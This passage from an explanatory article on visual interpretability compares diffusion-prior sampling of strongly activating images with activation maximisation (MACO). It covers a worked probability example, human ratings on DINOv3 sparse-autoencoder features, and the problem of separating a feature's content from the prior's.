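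All of this concerns worst-case guarantees, and a trained network may behave much better. The researchers still recommend feature visualisation for exploring what a unit might do, but not for confirming a hypothesis, and they advise combining it with real images from a data set.

### Sampling strongly activating images instead of maximising

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that maximising is the wrong aim even when it succeeds. The image with the highest activation may resemble none of the images to which a unit normally responds. Similarly, the density of a standard Gaussian is highest at zero, which is a uniform grey image in normalised pixels, but samples from it are far from zero and look like static.

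They look for a whole distribution of images instead. It should have a chosen average activation and otherwise stay as close as possible to the distribution of natural images, p(x). If closeness means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, the solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

where s(x) is the activation and β controls how strongly the distribution favours it.

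Suppose 90 per cent of natural images give an activation of 0, 8 per cent give 2, and 2 per cent give 4. With β = 1, the shares become 35, 23 and 42 per cent. The strongest images are now the most common, but the moderate ones also appear, whereas maximising would show only the strongest.

Zhou and colleagues draw from this distribution using a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. At each denoising step, the model predicts the finished image, and the program slightly adjusts the current image to increase the activation that the predicted image produces. This only approximates the formula, because the exact correction at each step is unknown.

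They tested the method on 100 features that a form of sparse autoencoder had found in the vision model DINOv3. Four people looked at four images per feature, without knowing which method had made them, and rated how clearly the images shared a concept on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was about 2.9 for sampling and about 2 for MACO, at similar activations. Two AI models gave similar ratings, also higher for sampling. But the people differed widely. One rated sampling 2.90 and MACO 2.77, and another rated them 3.57 and 1.02.

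Sampling took 96 seconds per image on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 48 for MACO, so two MACO restarts take about as long as one sample. Sampling also used nearly twice as much memory.

Maximising can miss part of what a feature responds to. For one feature, samples at moderate activations contained green surfaces and white lines, like those of a tennis court. Samples at high activations always contained a tennis ball, while the background varied more. Someone who saw only the images with the highest activations would probably call the feature a ball detector and overlook its response to the court.

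The main objection to using a diffusion model is that it biases what the images contain. *Feature Visualization* warned in 2017 that, with a learned prior, it may be unclear what came from the network and what from the prior. Fel and colleagues consider the two influences impossible to separate, and designed MACO to avoid such priors.

Some evidence counts against the strongest version of this claim. In the 2016 generator study, Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. They altered the images by shuffling their quarters for the first network, swapping their colour channels for the second and blurring them for the third. They used the same generator for all three networks. The optimised images for the altered classes showed these alterations, while those for the ordinary classes often looked normal, so the generator hadn't forced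 every image to look natural.

But these were output units trained on thousands of altered images, so they had strong and consistent preferences. A hidden unit with a weaker preference might have less influence on the result. Image quality also fell when the network had a different architecture from the one used to train the generator.

Zhou and colleagues tested how their prior affected the results by replacing it with a diffusion model trained only on faces. One automatic score of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and another barely changed, from 6.78 to 6.74. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the explanations. But these scores can't show how much, because they measure how good an image looks, not whether it describes the feature correctly. A sharp picture of a face could score well for a feature that has nothing to do with faces. The human ratings have a similar limit,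 because people rated whether four images shared a clear concept, not whether that concept came from the feature or the prior.

They acknowledge that a prior based on natural images may miss patterns that matter to the network but don't look natural. That would be a serious drawback in backdoor detection, where the trigger can be a small artificial patch. It matters less when the goal is to understand how a unit responds to ordinary photographs.

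Visualising the same feature with two quite different priors would give a partial check on which content comes from the feature. Content that appears with both priors is more likely to come from the feature, and content that changes with the prior probably doesn't. Drawing more samples from one diffusion model can't provide this check, because every sample shares the same prior.
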